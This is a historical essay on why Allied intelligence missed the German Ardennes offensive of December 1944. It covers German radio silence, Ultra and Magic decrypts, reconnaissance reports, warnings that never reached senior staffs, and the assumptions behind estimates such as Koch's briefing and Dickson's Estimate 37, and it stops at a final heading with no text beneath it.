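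The Germans mostly suspected that a traitor had sold the daily settings or that the enemy had captured them. They responded by multiplying the settings, tightening procedures and investigating people who handled the keys. Those steps made the codebreakers' work harder, but the Germans kept the machine. They also recommended the enciphered teleprinter as a safe alternative. At security conferences that began in November 1944, General Gimmler, who coordinated cipher security for the armed forces, advised sending top-secret material by teleprinter or courier. Bletchley Park was also reading the teleprinter traffic, which it called Fish. Gimmler would not have given that advice if he had known the extent of the Allied success. Meyer's evidence is compatible with HistoryNet's careful version of the usual view, that the Germans never realised how extensively the Allies had compromised their ciphers.

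The Germans had good reasons for ordering radio silence that did not depend on Enigma. The first was traffic analysis, which German signals officers had used successfully themselves. In 1940 and 1941 they had identified British divisions and traced the chain of command above them before solving a single message. They had also seen silence work against them. Praun writes that it completely hid the Allied raid on Dieppe in 1942 from his service, and that it let the Allies surprise the Germans again in Normandy in June 1944.

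Habit was another reason. The planners hid the artillery using a scheme from Ludendorff's offensive of March 1918, which had surprised the British and French long before Enigma came into use. Many of the other security rules came from 1940. Hitler also feared traitors, especially after the July attempt on his life. By the autumn he had realised that secrets were reaching the Allies, but he blamed disloyal Germans (Decision Games' *Objective Antwerp* (2023)). To stop them, he introduced measures such as oaths, watched couriers and hand-delivered orders, which also kept the orders off the air, where Bletchley Park could have read them.

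Deutsch writes in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* that Hitler had thus "unwittingly" cancelled out Ultra. He adds that the radio silence should itself have warned the Allies. Decrypts did reveal an order imposing it, but on the Ardennes front Jodl had tried to keep the Allies from hearing any drop in traffic.

Even if the panzer armies had used their radios normally, the Allies might have been unable to read many of their messages. In mid-November, during a change of German call signs, Bletchley Park was reading only 18 per cent of the German army's Enigma traffic, down from about 30 per cent in March, according to Ratcliff. It was reading 77 per cent of the air force's. With normal radio use, though, the Allies could still have located and counted the army signals they could not read. Van Doren points out that the Germans never achieved complete silence, and the air force and the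 railways still had to arrange their share of the preparations.

### What the Germans heard from the Americans

In the same weeks the Germans learned a great deal from American radio. Praun says that his service identified the American units in the sectors of the coming attack, recognised how weak they were, and could tell that the Americans had not strengthened their lines or placed reserves behind them. Just before the attack, three interception companies working for Model's army group reported that the Americans were as careless as ever on the radio and on commercial telephone lines, and that no reinforcements were on their way to the Ardennes.

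Praun was describing his own service, and Cole took the report of the three companies from Praun's history, so Cole's account does not independently confirm Praun's. The war diary of Rundstedt's headquarters is better evidence. On 15 December, his intelligence staff recorded that the four American infantry divisions in the path of the attack were in their usual places and that two of them were exhausted. The day before, the staff had identified a new American division well to the north. For some days, its maps had also shown a question mark for another division opposite the Eifel, which American deception troops were imitating in Middleton's sector. By the 15th, the American deception had failed, and the staff had decided that the division did not exist and removed it from the maps.

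The Germans managed this without breaking the best Allied ciphers. *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, notes that they thought the advanced American cipher machine, Sigaba, was unbreakable and so put little effort into attacking it. They relied instead on the traffic of divisions and smaller units. The Americans had plenty of radios and often sent messages in plain language. They also used a field cipher device whose messages took German codebreakers two to four days to solve in Normandy, but later only a few hours. One American army, which Praun thought was probably Patton's Third, gave away its passwords a day in advance. This carelessness was not inevitable, since the US Seventh Army in the south was so disciplined that the Germans learned very little from its traffic.

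The Germans learned even more after the attack began. American military police at all the main road junctions reported troop movements by radio, in a mixture of plain language and an easily broken cipher. The Germans could tell from these reports which divisions were coming, how long their columns were and how fast they were travelling, so they knew roughly when resistance would stiffen. They once predicted an armoured division's move to the Liège–Aachen area 24 hours ahead. Praun believed this information could have changed the outcome if Germany had had more troops. As it was, German commanders knew American reinforcements were coming but could not stop them.

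## What the decrypts and other sources still showed

The panzer armies could keep radio silence while they assembled, but they needed trains, fighter cover and aerial photographs, and the Germans who supplied these still used radio. The Allies also had Magic, the decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages, and reports from their own pilots and front-line troops. By 15 December they had good evidence from these sources that Germany would attack in the west, some evidence of where, and very little of when.

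Allied codebreakers could read hardly any of the German army's own traffic. In *Records and Memory*, the blogger siginthistorian (2025), a former historian of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, quotes a history that Bletchley Park's traffic analysts wrote in the summer of 1945. Codebreakers broke Bantam, the main army Enigma key in the west, only three times in November 1944. The analysts concluded that army decrypts therefore gave no sign of the offensive.

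Van Doren counts 29 decrypts, or groups of decrypts, from 18 September to 15 December about German preparations for the offensive. Many were air force and railway messages. He took them from Bennett's book, and both men chose them knowing that the attack had happened. At Bennett's average of 40 to 50 signals a day about the western front, Hut 3 would have sent commanders between 3,000 and 3,800 such signals from 1 October to 15 December, and an intelligence officer had to pick out the important ones.

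### Evidence that an attack was coming

The main decrypts on the build-up appear below. Most are from Van Doren's list, and a few are from Antony Beevor's history of the battle, part of which Shaplin has posted online.

| Date | What the Allies learned |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Four SS panzer divisions were to rest and refit for the new Sixth Panzer Army, under the SS general Sepp Dietrich |
| 20 October | The full refitting programme for German forces in the west |
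| 22 October | Hitler had personally ordered the Sixth Panzer Army's refit, and the army came directly under the armed forces high command |
| 26 October | Hitler wanted volunteers who knew English and American idiom for a special force in the west |
| 31 October | Göring required that all fighters be convertible to fighter-bombers within 24 hours |
| 3–10 November | Troop trains were moving for the Fifth Panzer and Seventh Armies, and the Sixth Panzer Army's headquarters was crossing to the west of the Rhine |
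| 16–23 November | The air force was assembling fighters in the Rhineland, an operation it called *Jägeraufmarsch*, and then announced that this was complete |
| 26–27 November | An SS corps headquarters south-west of Cologne had taken command of seven panzer divisions |
| 2 December | The high command was withdrawing 1,000 trucks from Italy for the Sixth Panzer Army |
| 5 December | The commanders of almost all the fighter wings in the west were meeting near Cologne |

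The Allies did not always get this news promptly. The Germans sent the refitting programme on 5 October, but the codebreakers did not read it until fifteen days later, and some other messages also took days to read.

By the end of November, the Allies knew that Germany had a rebuilt armoured army west of the Rhine and that Hitler took a personal interest in it. They could not tell from this whether it would attack or wait to counter-attack, because an army needs tanks, trucks and trains for either. Van Doren, following Bennett, sees Dietrich's appointment as a clear sign of an offensive, since he was known as a driving commander. But Hitler might have wanted such a man for a counter-attack too. The call for English speakers is harder to explain as part of a defence.

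The air force evidence was stronger. *Jägeraufmarsch* meant a build-up of fighters to support an operation, and German messages had used the term for the Allied build-up before the invasion of France. The order reversed a recent plan to strip both fronts of fighters and mass them over Germany against Allied bombers. Yet before 16 December the assembled units did not defend German cities, support the troops at the front, or protect the troop trains arriving in the west, although Model's army group kept asking for fighters to cover the trains. The Germans were evidently saving these aircraft for something. Göring's order about fighter-bombers suggested that they would attack ground troops, and soon after the meeting near Cologne a specialised ground-attack wing arrived from the eastern front.

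On 28 December the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service sent the Director of Military Intelligence a review of the Ultra evidence, *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* (The National Archives, 1944). Beevor quotes an inquiry, probably the same document, which found that the German air force had been preparing since the last week of October to move most of its strength to western airfields.

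Magic came closest to a plain statement of what Hitler intended. On 4 September he told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that he would open a large offensive in the west once the air force had recovered and a new army of more than a million men was ready. Oshima asked when, and Hitler said at the beginning of November. The Americans decoded Oshima's report on 8 September, five days before Hitler ordered the formation of the Sixth Panzer Army.

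The offensive had not begun by 15 November, when Oshima asked the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, whether Hitler had changed his mind. Ribbentrop told him that Germany still planned to attack in the west but had not settled the time or the method. Rundstedt and Model had received the plan two weeks earlier, so Ribbentrop either did not know about it or kept it from Oshima. The Americans distributed a summary of this conversation on 20 November and the full text on the 23rd. The next day they decoded Oshima's own view that Germany would have to fight its way out in one direction or another, perhaps after the current Allied offensive had failed.

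An intelligence officer could find reasons to discount these reports. The date Hitler gave had passed, Oshima had not committed himself to the view that the attack would come in the west, and German leaders had good reason to sound confident to an ally. But Marshall had written that summer that Oshima's messages were the main American source on Hitler's intentions in Europe. Hitler and Ribbentrop had also described the same intention ten weeks apart, and decrypts from the weeks between showed the forces being prepared.

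Captured German officers were also talking about an offensive. In the second week of November, the British secretly recorded General Heinrich Eberbach in a prisoner-of-war camp repeating a newly captured general's claim that 46 divisions would attack in the west. A captured lieutenant had heard the same figure and expected the attack in November. British interrogators sent their report to the War Office in London on 28 November, and it went on to SHAEF. Beevor supposes that SHAEF dismissed it as a hopeful rumour because the number seemed impossible. The number was too high. Cole puts the original plan at 38 divisions and the force available in early December at about 30. Even so, the officers and Oshima had heard from different people that an offensive was coming in the west.

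### Evidence of where

Several decrypts pointed towards the Ardennes. On 5 November Model's Army Group B asked for fighter protection while important troop trains unloaded around Cologne. About thirty similar requests followed over the next six weeks, and the places the army group wanted protected shifted until they were directly east of the Ardennes. On 2 December it asked with special urgency for protection in the Moselle valley, at the southern end of the sector. An air force message of the same day showed that twelve formations were moving there. One was the Führer Escort Brigade, which the Germans had built up from Hitler's personal guard and were unlikely to send to a quiet front for a rest.

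Army Group B's requests for air reconnaissance revealed more. On 24 November it urgently asked for flights over the Eupen and Malmédy area, where the Sixth Panzer Army was to advance, and along the line from Prüm to Houffalize, the route planned for the 116th Panzer Division. It repeated these requests almost daily for three weeks. From 29 November it also asked daily for reconnaissance of the Meuse crossings between Liège and Givet. On 8 December the air force gave this work to its new Arado 234 jets, which it also needed for urgent flights over Allied ports and airfields.

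An officer who marked all these places on a map would have seen a path from the Eifel across the Ardennes to the Meuse. The requests could have been defensive, since American reserves might use the same roads and bridges. But a German army that meant to fight near Cologne had little reason to keep asking about Houffalize. The requests were probably Ultra's best evidence of where the Germans would attack, and the Allies began to receive it three weeks beforehand.

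Allied pilots saw much of the German movement. The 67th Tactical Reconnaissance Group, which supported the First Army, flew 361 missions in the month before the attack, and its staff judged 242 of them successful. In the last week of November, this group and another supporting the Third Army noticed many more columns on the roads. On 30 November pilots reported a drastic increase in rail traffic west of the Rhine. They also saw flatcars loaded with Tiger tanks and many hospital trains, which an army brings forward when it expects casualties. At night the crews of two weak night-fighter squadrons kept reporting the lights of large movements.

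These sightings were poor evidence of where the trains were going. The Tigers were on the lines around Euskirchen, where trains could go north-west towards the Roer or south into the Eifel. On the night of 6–7 December, airmen reported fifty searchlights near Kaiserslautern, opposite Patton's army, but the railway also ran from there to Trier, one of the main unloading points opposite VIII Corps. The Allies were attacking on the Roer and the Saar and expected German reinforcements to go there, so most staffs assumed that these trains were going there too.

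The Americans flew many reconnaissance missions over the Eifel in November, before most of the assault troops arrived, but few in the final days. Bad weather was only part of the reason, since it grounded all American reconnaissance aircraft on just one day between 10 and 15 December. The 67th Group flew 71 missions in those six days, but only three were directly opposite VIII Corps, all over Trier on the 14th. Pilots on one of them found clear weather, but those on another two hours later met haze and saw very little. Middleton's divisions had asked for many more flights, but higher headquarters put those requests at the bottom of the list, below those from the Roer and the Saar.

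SHAEF knew that German troops were moving into the Eifel. Its intelligence summary of 10 December mentioned air reports of continuing movement towards the area and added that "the procession is not yet ended". The staff thought the troops were stopping there on the way to other fronts. By the same day Bradley's headquarters had noticed trains unloading near Bitburg, close to the centre of the German assembly area. On 13 December the intelligence officer of the 4th Infantry Division, at the southern end of the VIII Corps front, briefed his commander on a large build-up around the town.

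On 14 December a woman who had escaped from the German side told the 28th Infantry Division that the woods near Bitburg were full of German equipment. Her answers impressed the division's G-2, so VIII Corps sent her to First Army headquarters. According to Beevor, she had also seen bridging equipment. This mattered because rivers separated the two sides along most of VIII Corps's front, and an army that intended to stay behind them would not have needed bridges.

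Not all the human sources agreed with her. Several prisoners spoke of an attack to recapture Aachen as a Christmas present for Hitler. They were right that an attack was coming soon, but Aachen was well to the north, near the front where the Allies already expected a counter-attack.

### Evidence of when

The decrypts that Van Doren and Beevor describe contain only one date for the offensive. Hitler had told Oshima it would come at the beginning of November, and that date had passed. Later decrypts showed at most that something would happen soon. On 1 December, for example, the codebreakers learned that the Germans had cancelled courses for Nazi political officers because of an "impending special operation". Beevor suggests that Allied staffs paid little attention to this phrase because the Germans called so many things special.

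The radio silence of the SS divisions is the best-known sign that the attack was close. Beevor writes that Bletchley Park discovered on 1 December that all SS formations were under radio silence. Van Doren gives 10 December, based on a message from Jagdkorps II, an air force fighter command, which revealed that the SS formations were observing silence. The message does not show that the silence began that day, so the two dates probably refer to two reports of a single order, already in force on 1 December. Neither account gives enough of the wording to rule out a second order.

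Whichever date is right, the Allies knew of the silence at least six days before the attack. They could not infer the date of an attack from it, because the Germans had imposed silence before without attacking. The traffic analysts' history lists an order of 13 October, which covered the transfer of the Fifth Panzer Army, and another of 9 November for certain static units in the west. Analysts had learned from such cases that silence could mean a unit was moving, but an SS panzer army moving silently might have been on its way to defend the Roer.

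Only prisoners gave more exact warnings. On the evening of 15 December, the 4th and 106th Divisions captured four Germans between them, the first two at 6.30. All four said that fresh troops were arriving and that a big attack would come on the 16th or 17th, or at least before Christmas. Two were deserters who did not take it very seriously, because their officers had promised such attacks before. The other two were wounded. One seems to have impressed his interrogators, but he was on morphine, and they decided to question him again later. The attack began less than twelve hours after the first two were captured. Even if everyone had believed the prisoners, there would have been time to wake the troops and man the guns but not to bring up another division.

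### Warnings that stopped on the way

Some of the analysts who noticed the preparations did not report what they thought. Neil Webster worked at Bletchley Park in the section that combined decrypts with traffic analysis. Some forty years later, he recalled a message that set up a new radio network for the German armoured divisions, including some from the Russian front. It ordered them to stay silent apart from occasional calls too short for anyone to take a bearing on the transmitter. Allied operators listened on the frequency and heard exactly that. Webster wanted to tell Hut 3 that this looked like preparation for a counter-offensive. The officers of his unit met and decided against it because they would look silly if they were wrong.

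Webster may have misremembered some of this. The 1945 history, which he helped to write, records a new Sixth Panzer Army network on 28 November. He may have meant that one, which would fit with a silence already in force on 1 December, but the passage that siginthistorian quotes does not mention the meeting. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed the air intelligence section in Hut 3, later told Webster not to feel too badly about it. He said Hut 3 had already been suspicious because of the railway traffic and other signs, but it left broad conclusions to SHAEF. Bennett, who also worked in Hut 3, wrote that no record shows what Hut 3 thought about the evidence, or whether it had a collective opinion.

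Jay Von Werlhof, a former traffic analyst in the 114th Signal Radio Intelligence Company, told a similar story in a veterans' magazine in 2003. The American company intercepted German radio for the 12th Army Group and covered the front opposite V Corps. He wrote that between 9 and 14 December 1944 his platoon identified several units of the Sixth Panzer Army and located eight German divisions south of Monschau and three more to the north. The platoon's lieutenant compared its map of 11 December with records from higher headquarters, which showed only four divisions along a longer stretch of front. The records also listed some of the units on the platoon's map as destroyed, in rest areas or in Russia. The lieutenant refused to send the map or a later revised version, to avoid embarrassing himself and the company. The company did send daily reports to First Army and SHAEF, and these showed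 increasing activity.

If Von Werlhof was right, the lieutenant rejected new evidence because it disagreed with the old records it could have corrected. But the story depends on Von Werlhof's memory after almost sixty years. *Reading the Enemy's Mail* (Harley, 1993) explains that little of the company's operational record survives, because the work was secret and the company destroyed most of its papers. The surviving monthly totals show 59 fixes (positions worked out from several bearings) in December, up from 25 in November. The December total is large enough to include Von Werlhof's divisions, but it also covers two weeks of battle, when German radios were busy again. Leonard Cizewski's page on the unit, *114th Signal Radio Intelligence Company* (2021), doesn't confirm the story because it repeats it from Van Doren.

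Other evidence makes the map harder to believe. Von Werlhof remembered fixes from five bearings each, but the message Webster recalled told German operators to stop transmitting before anyone could take a bearing. The intercept company that served VIII Corps, further south, had little indication from radio that an attack was coming. The lieutenant may well have held back a map, but nobody can now check how accurate it was.

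Infantrymen also had trouble getting their warnings passed on. From 10 to 14 December Captain Joe Soya's company of the 28th Division held a position overlooking the German lines across the river Our. Soya told Van Doren in 1982 that German patrols kept approaching his men and disappearing without a fight, and that every night he heard shooting and what sounded like tanks. On the 13th he asked his new battalion commander to report this to the intelligence staffs. The commander asked whether he was getting nervous and told him the area was quiet. Another company replaced Soya's the next day.

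Cole found seven warning signs in VIII Corps reports from 13 to 15 December: the woman's story, the four prisoners, and the 28th and 106th Divisions' reports of night traffic. The 28th discounted its report because it had heard the same noise three weeks earlier, when a German unit had pulled out. The 106th was too new to the sector to judge what was normal. One of its regimental commanders rebuked his intelligence officer for describing the noise as enemy movement.

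Four of the seven signs reached corps headquarters, which forwarded them to First Army. Only one, the report of heavy traffic, reached Bradley's headquarters, and his staff explained it away at their briefing on 16 December.

Van Doren went through six books on the battle and found 24 front-line reports of German preparations from the same three days. Four had reached First Army and one had reached the 12th Army Group. Cole's history was one of the six books, so these five are probably the ones Cole had traced. Van Doren's count therefore adds to the reports that got lost, but doesn't show that any more got through. Both men could count only recorded reports, and historians were more likely to mention a report if it had turned out to be right. Troops along the 85-mile front must also have reported many noises that meant nothing.

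The air forces made the first interpretation of pilots' reports, and ground headquarters had the final responsibility for analysing them, but the two had little contact during this work. The official air force history, which Cole quotes, describes a "twilight zone" between them in which nobody was clearly responsible.

The front-line troops could not combine what they saw with the decrypts. The rules on Ultra kept Army Group B's decrypted reconnaissance requests from VIII Corps, so Middleton's staff did not know that the Germans were studying the roads behind the corps. Bradley's staff received Ultra but almost none of the local reports. Deming cites the VIII Corps history, which records that the corps's intelligence channels had given no inkling of an offensive on this scale.

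By 16 December the 99th Division, which held the southern part of V Corps's front, had identified only three of the twelve German divisions assembling opposite it, and VIII Corps had identified four of ten. Koch, at the next headquarters to the south, had a better estimate. He saw Ultra every day, which VIII Corps did not. On 9 December, when VIII Corps believed it faced only four divisions, he told Patton that there were four in the line opposite the corps and five more in reserve.

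## Why the Allies believed Germany could not attack, and who disagreed

Most Allied staffs had noticed parts of the German build-up, but they had already decided how much Germany could still do. Cole sums up their view as being that the enemy could do something, but not much. At the end of October SHAEF expected Germany soon to have enough panzer and parachute troops in reserve to strike the Allies, probably in the north, and by December most headquarters expected some kind of counter-attack. But they thought a large offensive through the Ardennes before the Allies had crossed the Roer was impossible, or at least pointless.

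The Allied argument that Germany could not attack has to be pieced together from summaries, briefings and later letters. The Allies believed Germany lacked the fuel, men and aircraft for a large offensive. They thought Rundstedt was in command and was too cautious to gamble. They also believed that tanks could do little in the Ardennes in winter, and that a sensible enemy would save his armoured reserve for the battle in front of the Rhine.

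Eisenhower told Marshall on 10 January 1945 that he and Bradley had discussed a German offensive in the Ardennes in early November and had agreed that it would not be worthwhile for the Germans. They thought that the "Volkssturm" would be no good in an attack, that winter would prevent regular supply, and that the Allies were too strong for the Germans to reach anything vital. Eisenhower had the wrong name for the new infantry divisions in the attack, which were the army's Volksgrenadier divisions. The Volkssturm was a home-guard militia. He had made the same mistake on 21 December, when he told Marshall that everyone had been astonished at how well these troops could attack.

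### Fuel, men and aircraft

The Allies had good reason to think Germany was short of fuel. In November alone their heavy bombers dropped 37,096 tons of bombs on German oil production, and Ultra seemed to confirm that the bombing was working. *Battle of the Bulge* (Barth, 1993), a study for the US Army War College, says that German air force units reported fuel shortages almost daily and described how they were cutting flying hours. Intelligence officers concluded that the whole air force was equally short, and nobody considered that the high command might be saving fuel.

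The messages were accurate, but a squadron can run short of fuel either because the country has none or because someone above it is holding fuel back, as Hitler was. By 16 December his quartermasters had delivered the promised 4.68 million gallons to Rundstedt's command, although perhaps half was still in dumps near the Rhine. Cole calculates that this reserve equalled what the German armies held just before the Normandy landings.

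Germany also had more men than the Allies supposed. *The Failure of German Logistics During the Ardennes Offensive of 1944* (Kennedy, 2000) puts the armed forces at over ten million at the beginning of September, even after losing more than a million soldiers since June. Heinrich Himmler, the new head of the Replacement Army, raised eighteen new divisions by taking men from the air force, the navy and staff offices, calling up others whom doctors had excused, and accepting volunteers of sixteen. The Allies met some of these recruits, including "stomach battalions" of men who needed special diets, and Barth writes that they took such prisoners as proof that Germany was running out of soldiers. Many of these men were indeed poor soldiers, but Hitler still had enough of them to fill an attacking force.

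National totals were a poor guide to what Germany could do in one place. An analyst could have been right that German armour was weak in the west and still have been badly wrong about the Ardennes. Cole counts 2,567 tanks and assault guns on the whole Western Front. Hitler gave 2,168 of them to Model's army group and the high command's reserve, which left about 400 for everyone else.

The premise about aircraft was closest to the truth. German factories turned out 3,031 single-engined fighters in September, three times as many as in February, but the air force lacked trained pilots and spare parts. Its largest effort to support the troops in the Ardennes was 849 flights on 18 December, and Allied fighters stopped most of the aircraft well short of the battlefield. Germany could still attack despite this weakness, because Hitler planned to do so in weather that would ground the Allied air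 forces too.

The strongest evidence against the view that Germany was exhausted is how much its railways carried before the attack. They moved forces equal to 66 divisions, and another seven divisions' worth went by road. These figures count some divisions more than once, because they went back across the Rhine to refit and then came west again. Hitler had twenty divisions ready for the first assault and five more close behind. Allied air attacks affected 27 of the rail movements but usually delayed them by no more than a day or two. About 500 trains carried supplies, of which bombing in October and November destroyed fifteen wagonloads.

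### Enough to attack, too little to win

Hitler had enough fuel to begin a powerful offensive, but he could not get fuel to the front fast enough to finish one. German quartermasters measured fuel in consumption units, each enough to move all of a formation's vehicles 63 miles. Model asked for five units. On 16 December his corps had one and a half to two units in their dumps, while as many as nine or ten may have been at railheads near the Rhine. The hills and mud of the Ardennes halved the distance a tank could travel on a full load, so the fuel in the forward dumps could move the tanks only 47 to 63 miles. That might just have taken them to the Meuse, but not to Antwerp.

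The Germans disagreed about how long the fuel reserve would last. Rundstedt's headquarters expected to burn 260,000 gallons a day, a rate at which 4.68 million gallons would last eighteen days. Some senior quartermasters expected consumption to be four times as high, so that the same amount would last only four and a half days. Actual use peaked on 18 December at close to 2,000 cubic metres, about 530,000 gallons, and had fallen by half on the 23rd because deliveries could not keep up.

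By then some of the best German divisions had already stopped. On 20 December the 12th SS Panzer Division had only a few gallons of fuel left, which were for its reconnaissance battalion. The next day the 2nd SS Panzer Division received orders to move but could not do so for 36 hours. The sky had not yet cleared, so Allied aircraft were not the main cause. Meanwhile the 10th SS Panzer Division sat in reserve near Bonn with eight consumption units of fuel. Cole concludes from this that the Germans lacked transport more than fuel. Kennedy's figures support him, since the German army accepted 45,917 new trucks in the first ten months of 1944 and lost 117,719.

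The Allied estimate of German fuel was therefore partly right. Panzer divisions did run dry, and Kennedy argues that poor logistics was the main reason the offensive failed. But the staffs had shown that a German offensive would probably fail, and they took this as a reason to think it would not happen. Pogue lists five reasons for Allied complacency in *The Winter Counteroffensives*, and two of them follow this reasoning. The Allies believed that the fuel shortage would make any offensive fail, and that any attack Germany could mount would only speed up its defeat.

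In mid-November, Dickson's staff at First Army wrote that Germany's immediate stocks of fuel were "probably ample" but that it might have difficulty sustaining an offensive. This was a good forecast of what happened a month later. To conclude from it that Germany would not attack, a staff also had to assume that the German commander would make the same calculation and act on it.

### Rundstedt and the sensible enemy

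Rundstedt made much the same calculation, and he doubted that his forces could cover more than half the distance to Antwerp. Allied staffs knew his reputation, which had grown during the stubborn German defence that autumn. They expected him to save his strength, counter-attack at a suitable moment and finally fall back to the Rhine. Cole thinks they would have been right if Rundstedt had been in charge, but Hitler made the decision.

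The Allies had some evidence of Hitler's role, since the decrypt of 22 October showed that the Sixth Panzer Army was directly under the high command. The staffs could have asked why Rundstedt did not control this army if it was a reserve for his defensive battle. Instead, Dickson wrote in his estimate of 10 December that Rundstedt was obviously conducting operations "without the benefit of intuition", a joke at Hitler's expense.

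Williams, Montgomery's intelligence chief, came closest to seeing the problem. In his 1980 talk, Pogue recalled an estimate in which Williams wrote that the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas if Hitler were still running the war. Williams then dismissed the idea because he believed Rundstedt, a cautious man, was running it. He understood Hitler well enough to predict roughly what he would do and when, but was wrong about who was in command. Pogue gives him credit for admitting at the start of his next report how wrong he had been.

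The belief about terrain was also partly true. German armies had come through the Ardennes in 1870 and 1940, but in better weather. The roads were narrow and winding, and most ran north to south, across the direction of the attack. In 1940 a German armoured column had reached the area around Stavelot in nine hours against slight resistance. In 1944 the leading SS column, under Joachim Peiper, arrived there only on the night of the second day and had to halt. German engineers expected to bridge the rivers in the centre within three or four hours but needed at least seven or eight.

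Bad ground and bad weather slowed the offensive, but they also helped the Germans to begin it. Fog hid the first assault troops, and cloud kept Allied aircraft away for a week. German planners had predicted that American commanders would consider the Ardennes unsuitable for large armoured operations, especially in poor weather. Hitler chose the sector mainly because it was weakly defended. The Americans had few troops there partly because they thought nobody would attack through it.

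The Allies thought a sensible enemy would save his tanks for the Rhine because they reasoned from their own plans. They were attacking towards the Ruhr, across ground that suited their own armour, so they expected the Germans to fight there. In Cole's phrase, they had "looked in a mirror for the enemy". Pogue found that intelligence reports repeatedly assumed the Germans would not attack under conditions in which the Allies would not. Keeping the reserve behind the Roer would have been the best defence, but it could only delay Germany's defeat, and Hitler was willing to risk the reserve for a chance of avoiding defeat.

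### How the staffs explained the contrary evidence

From September onwards, the staffs received reports that did not fit this argument well, and they found an explanation for each. When they learned that the Germans had issued strict orders to save petrol, they took this as a sign that Germany was about to run out. In fact, the orders were meant to build up a stock for the offensive. An army would issue the same orders whether it was running out of fuel or hoarding it, so the staffs needed to look at the fuel dumps to tell which was happening. Koch was doing this at Third Army and had recorded large dumps of ammunition and petrol on his map, according to the US Army article *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944* (Quinn, 2013).

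The Americans used the Ardennes to rest tired divisions and break in new ones, and they assumed that new German divisions in the Eifel were there for the same reasons. This fit the early evidence, because fresh German divisions had appeared opposite VIII Corps and soon left. By December, Cole writes, American intelligence treated any new division there as "no more than a bird of passage". During the week ending 3 December, SHAEF noticed tanks moving from the Rhine towards Bitburg but thought that departures from the area balanced the arrivals, though some of those departures never took place.

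The explanation also spread from one headquarters to another. First Army wrote of a "definite pattern" in which the Germans seasoned new divisions opposite VIII Corps before sending them elsewhere. VIII Corps said almost the same in a report six days before the attack, and added that the Germans evidently wanted the sector to stay quiet. A reader of both reports might have thought that two staffs had reached the same conclusion independently. On 15 December VIII Corps reported that an abrupt change in the enemy's routine suggested new troops had arrived. First Army commented that this was very likely one division relieving another.

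The Sixth Panzer Army was the hardest evidence to reconcile with the belief that Germany could not attack. In mid-November, SHAEF's staff wrote of a "truly colossal effort" to form or rebuild at least five panzer and five parachute divisions, and expected a final showdown before winter. They still thought it logical for Germany to use this force against the Allied attacks north of the Eifel. When the Germans kept most of their new armour out of the heavy fighting later that month, Allied staffs assumed they were saving it for the crossing of the Roer. They would have seen the panzer army as defending the Ruhr whether it joined the battle or stayed out, so neither outcome could have counted against their theory.

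By December the staffs disagreed about where this army was, though they remained just as certain of its purpose. Bradley's headquarters thought it might be around Bielefeld, far to the north-east of Cologne. First Army put it somewhere between the Roer and the Rhine, and Third Army between Düsseldorf and Cologne. SHAEF admitted on 10 December that it had no news beyond "vague rumours". The Allies interpreted German air movements similarly. On 15 December an air intelligence officer told the Allied air commanders that the German air force was still moving closer to the front, but that this was purely defensive.

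### Koch's briefing

On 9 December Koch gave Patton a special briefing in which he interpreted the same evidence as a threat. He had been tracking panzer divisions that disappeared from the front. Of fifteen in the west, only five were still in contact with the Allies in mid-November, and by 7 December the Germans had at least thirteen divisions of all kinds in reserve. On 18 November alone, airmen counted 226 trains north of the area where Third Army planned to advance. Koch also told Patton that VIII Corps faced almost three more German divisions than the whole of Third Army did.

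He then described what would happen if the Germans attacked there. The Americans had three infantry and two armoured divisions in the area, so the Germans would have a two-to-one advantage. After some discussion, Patton said that Third Army would be ready to meet whatever happened. He kept to his plan to attack on the Saar on 19 December, but told his staff to begin outline planning for a threat from the north. Zabecki adds that on 12 December Patton asked for specific counter-attack plans in case the Germans broke deep into VIII Corps's sector. Patton had been uneasy about that sector since at least 25 November, when he wrote in his diary that First Army was making "a terrible mistake" in leaving VIII Corps static.

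This was the best warning of the four, but Quinn goes too far in calling it a prediction. Koch said only that the enemy was able to attack VIII Corps. In their weekly report two days later, his staff wrote of a "spoiling offensive" to disrupt the Allied advance, and *The Winter Counteroffensives* records that by the 13th Third Army expected the Sixth Panzer Army to attack between Aachen and Düren, well to the north. Patton was not convinced either. When Bradley took an armoured division from him on the evening of the 16th, Patton tried to get another so heavily engaged on the Saar that Bradley could not take it too. He later admitted that this showed how little he had understood how serious the attack was. The planning was still useful, and by midnight on 18 December part of that second division was already driving north.

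### Dickson's Estimate 37

Dickson's Estimate 37, dated 10 December, is the most quoted warning and contained several good observations. He reported a build-up around Bitburg and Wittlich, opposite the Ardennes, and noticed that new prisoners had unusually high morale and seemed eager to return to the fight. He also cited a captured order calling for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect" to report to the commando leader Otto Skorzeny, and inferred that the Germans were planning sabotage and attacks on command posts. He expected Germany to stake everything on a counter-offensive.

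But Dickson expected the attack to come between Roermond and Schleiden. That stretch covered part of the British front, all of the US Ninth Army's and less than half of First Army's, and its southern end was slightly north of the Ardennes. He listed four things the enemy could do: continue to hold his present line, launch a concentrated counter-attack at a time and place of his choosing, retreat across the Rhine, or collapse. He expected the counter-attack once the main American forces had crossed the Roer, which they had not done. Hodges could not have concluded from this that he should reinforce Middleton. The estimate also repeated the theory that new divisions opposite VIII Corps were there to gain experience.

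After the war Dickson showed Pogue a map of the German armoured reserves that his staff had marked as air targets on 8 December, and pointed out that half of them lay south of Cologne. Pogue counted 29 targets in the northern part, 26 of them top priority, and 24 in the part closer to the Ardennes, ten of them top priority. The map fitted an attack near Aachen at least as well as one in the Ardennes. Rosengarten, Dickson's Ultra officer, claimed less for the estimate than Dickson did. In his account, which Van Doren quotes, it was meant to warn that the Sixth Panzer Army was still uncommitted and so available for a counter-offensive.

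Dickson came closer on the date. His report of 15 December said that many prisoners spoke of an attack between the 17th and the 25th, but he thought it might be a "limited scale offensive" to give German civilians a victory for Christmas. He then went to Paris, and told Pogue in 1952 that he had already given every warning he could, had had no leave since Normandy, and had decided to risk being away. Hodges did not believe this and said that Dickson would not have gone if he had expected an attack.

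Accounts also differ on how Hodges reacted to Estimate 37. Dickson said that Hodges read it, asked Bradley for two more divisions and was refused. Hodges told Pogue that everyone had thought the Germans were preparing to attack when the Americans crossed the Roer. Bradley wrote that Hodges had not telephoned him with any warning. Hodges's and Bradley's recollections therefore count against Dickson's story, although both men had reasons to forget such a request.

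### Strong and Barton

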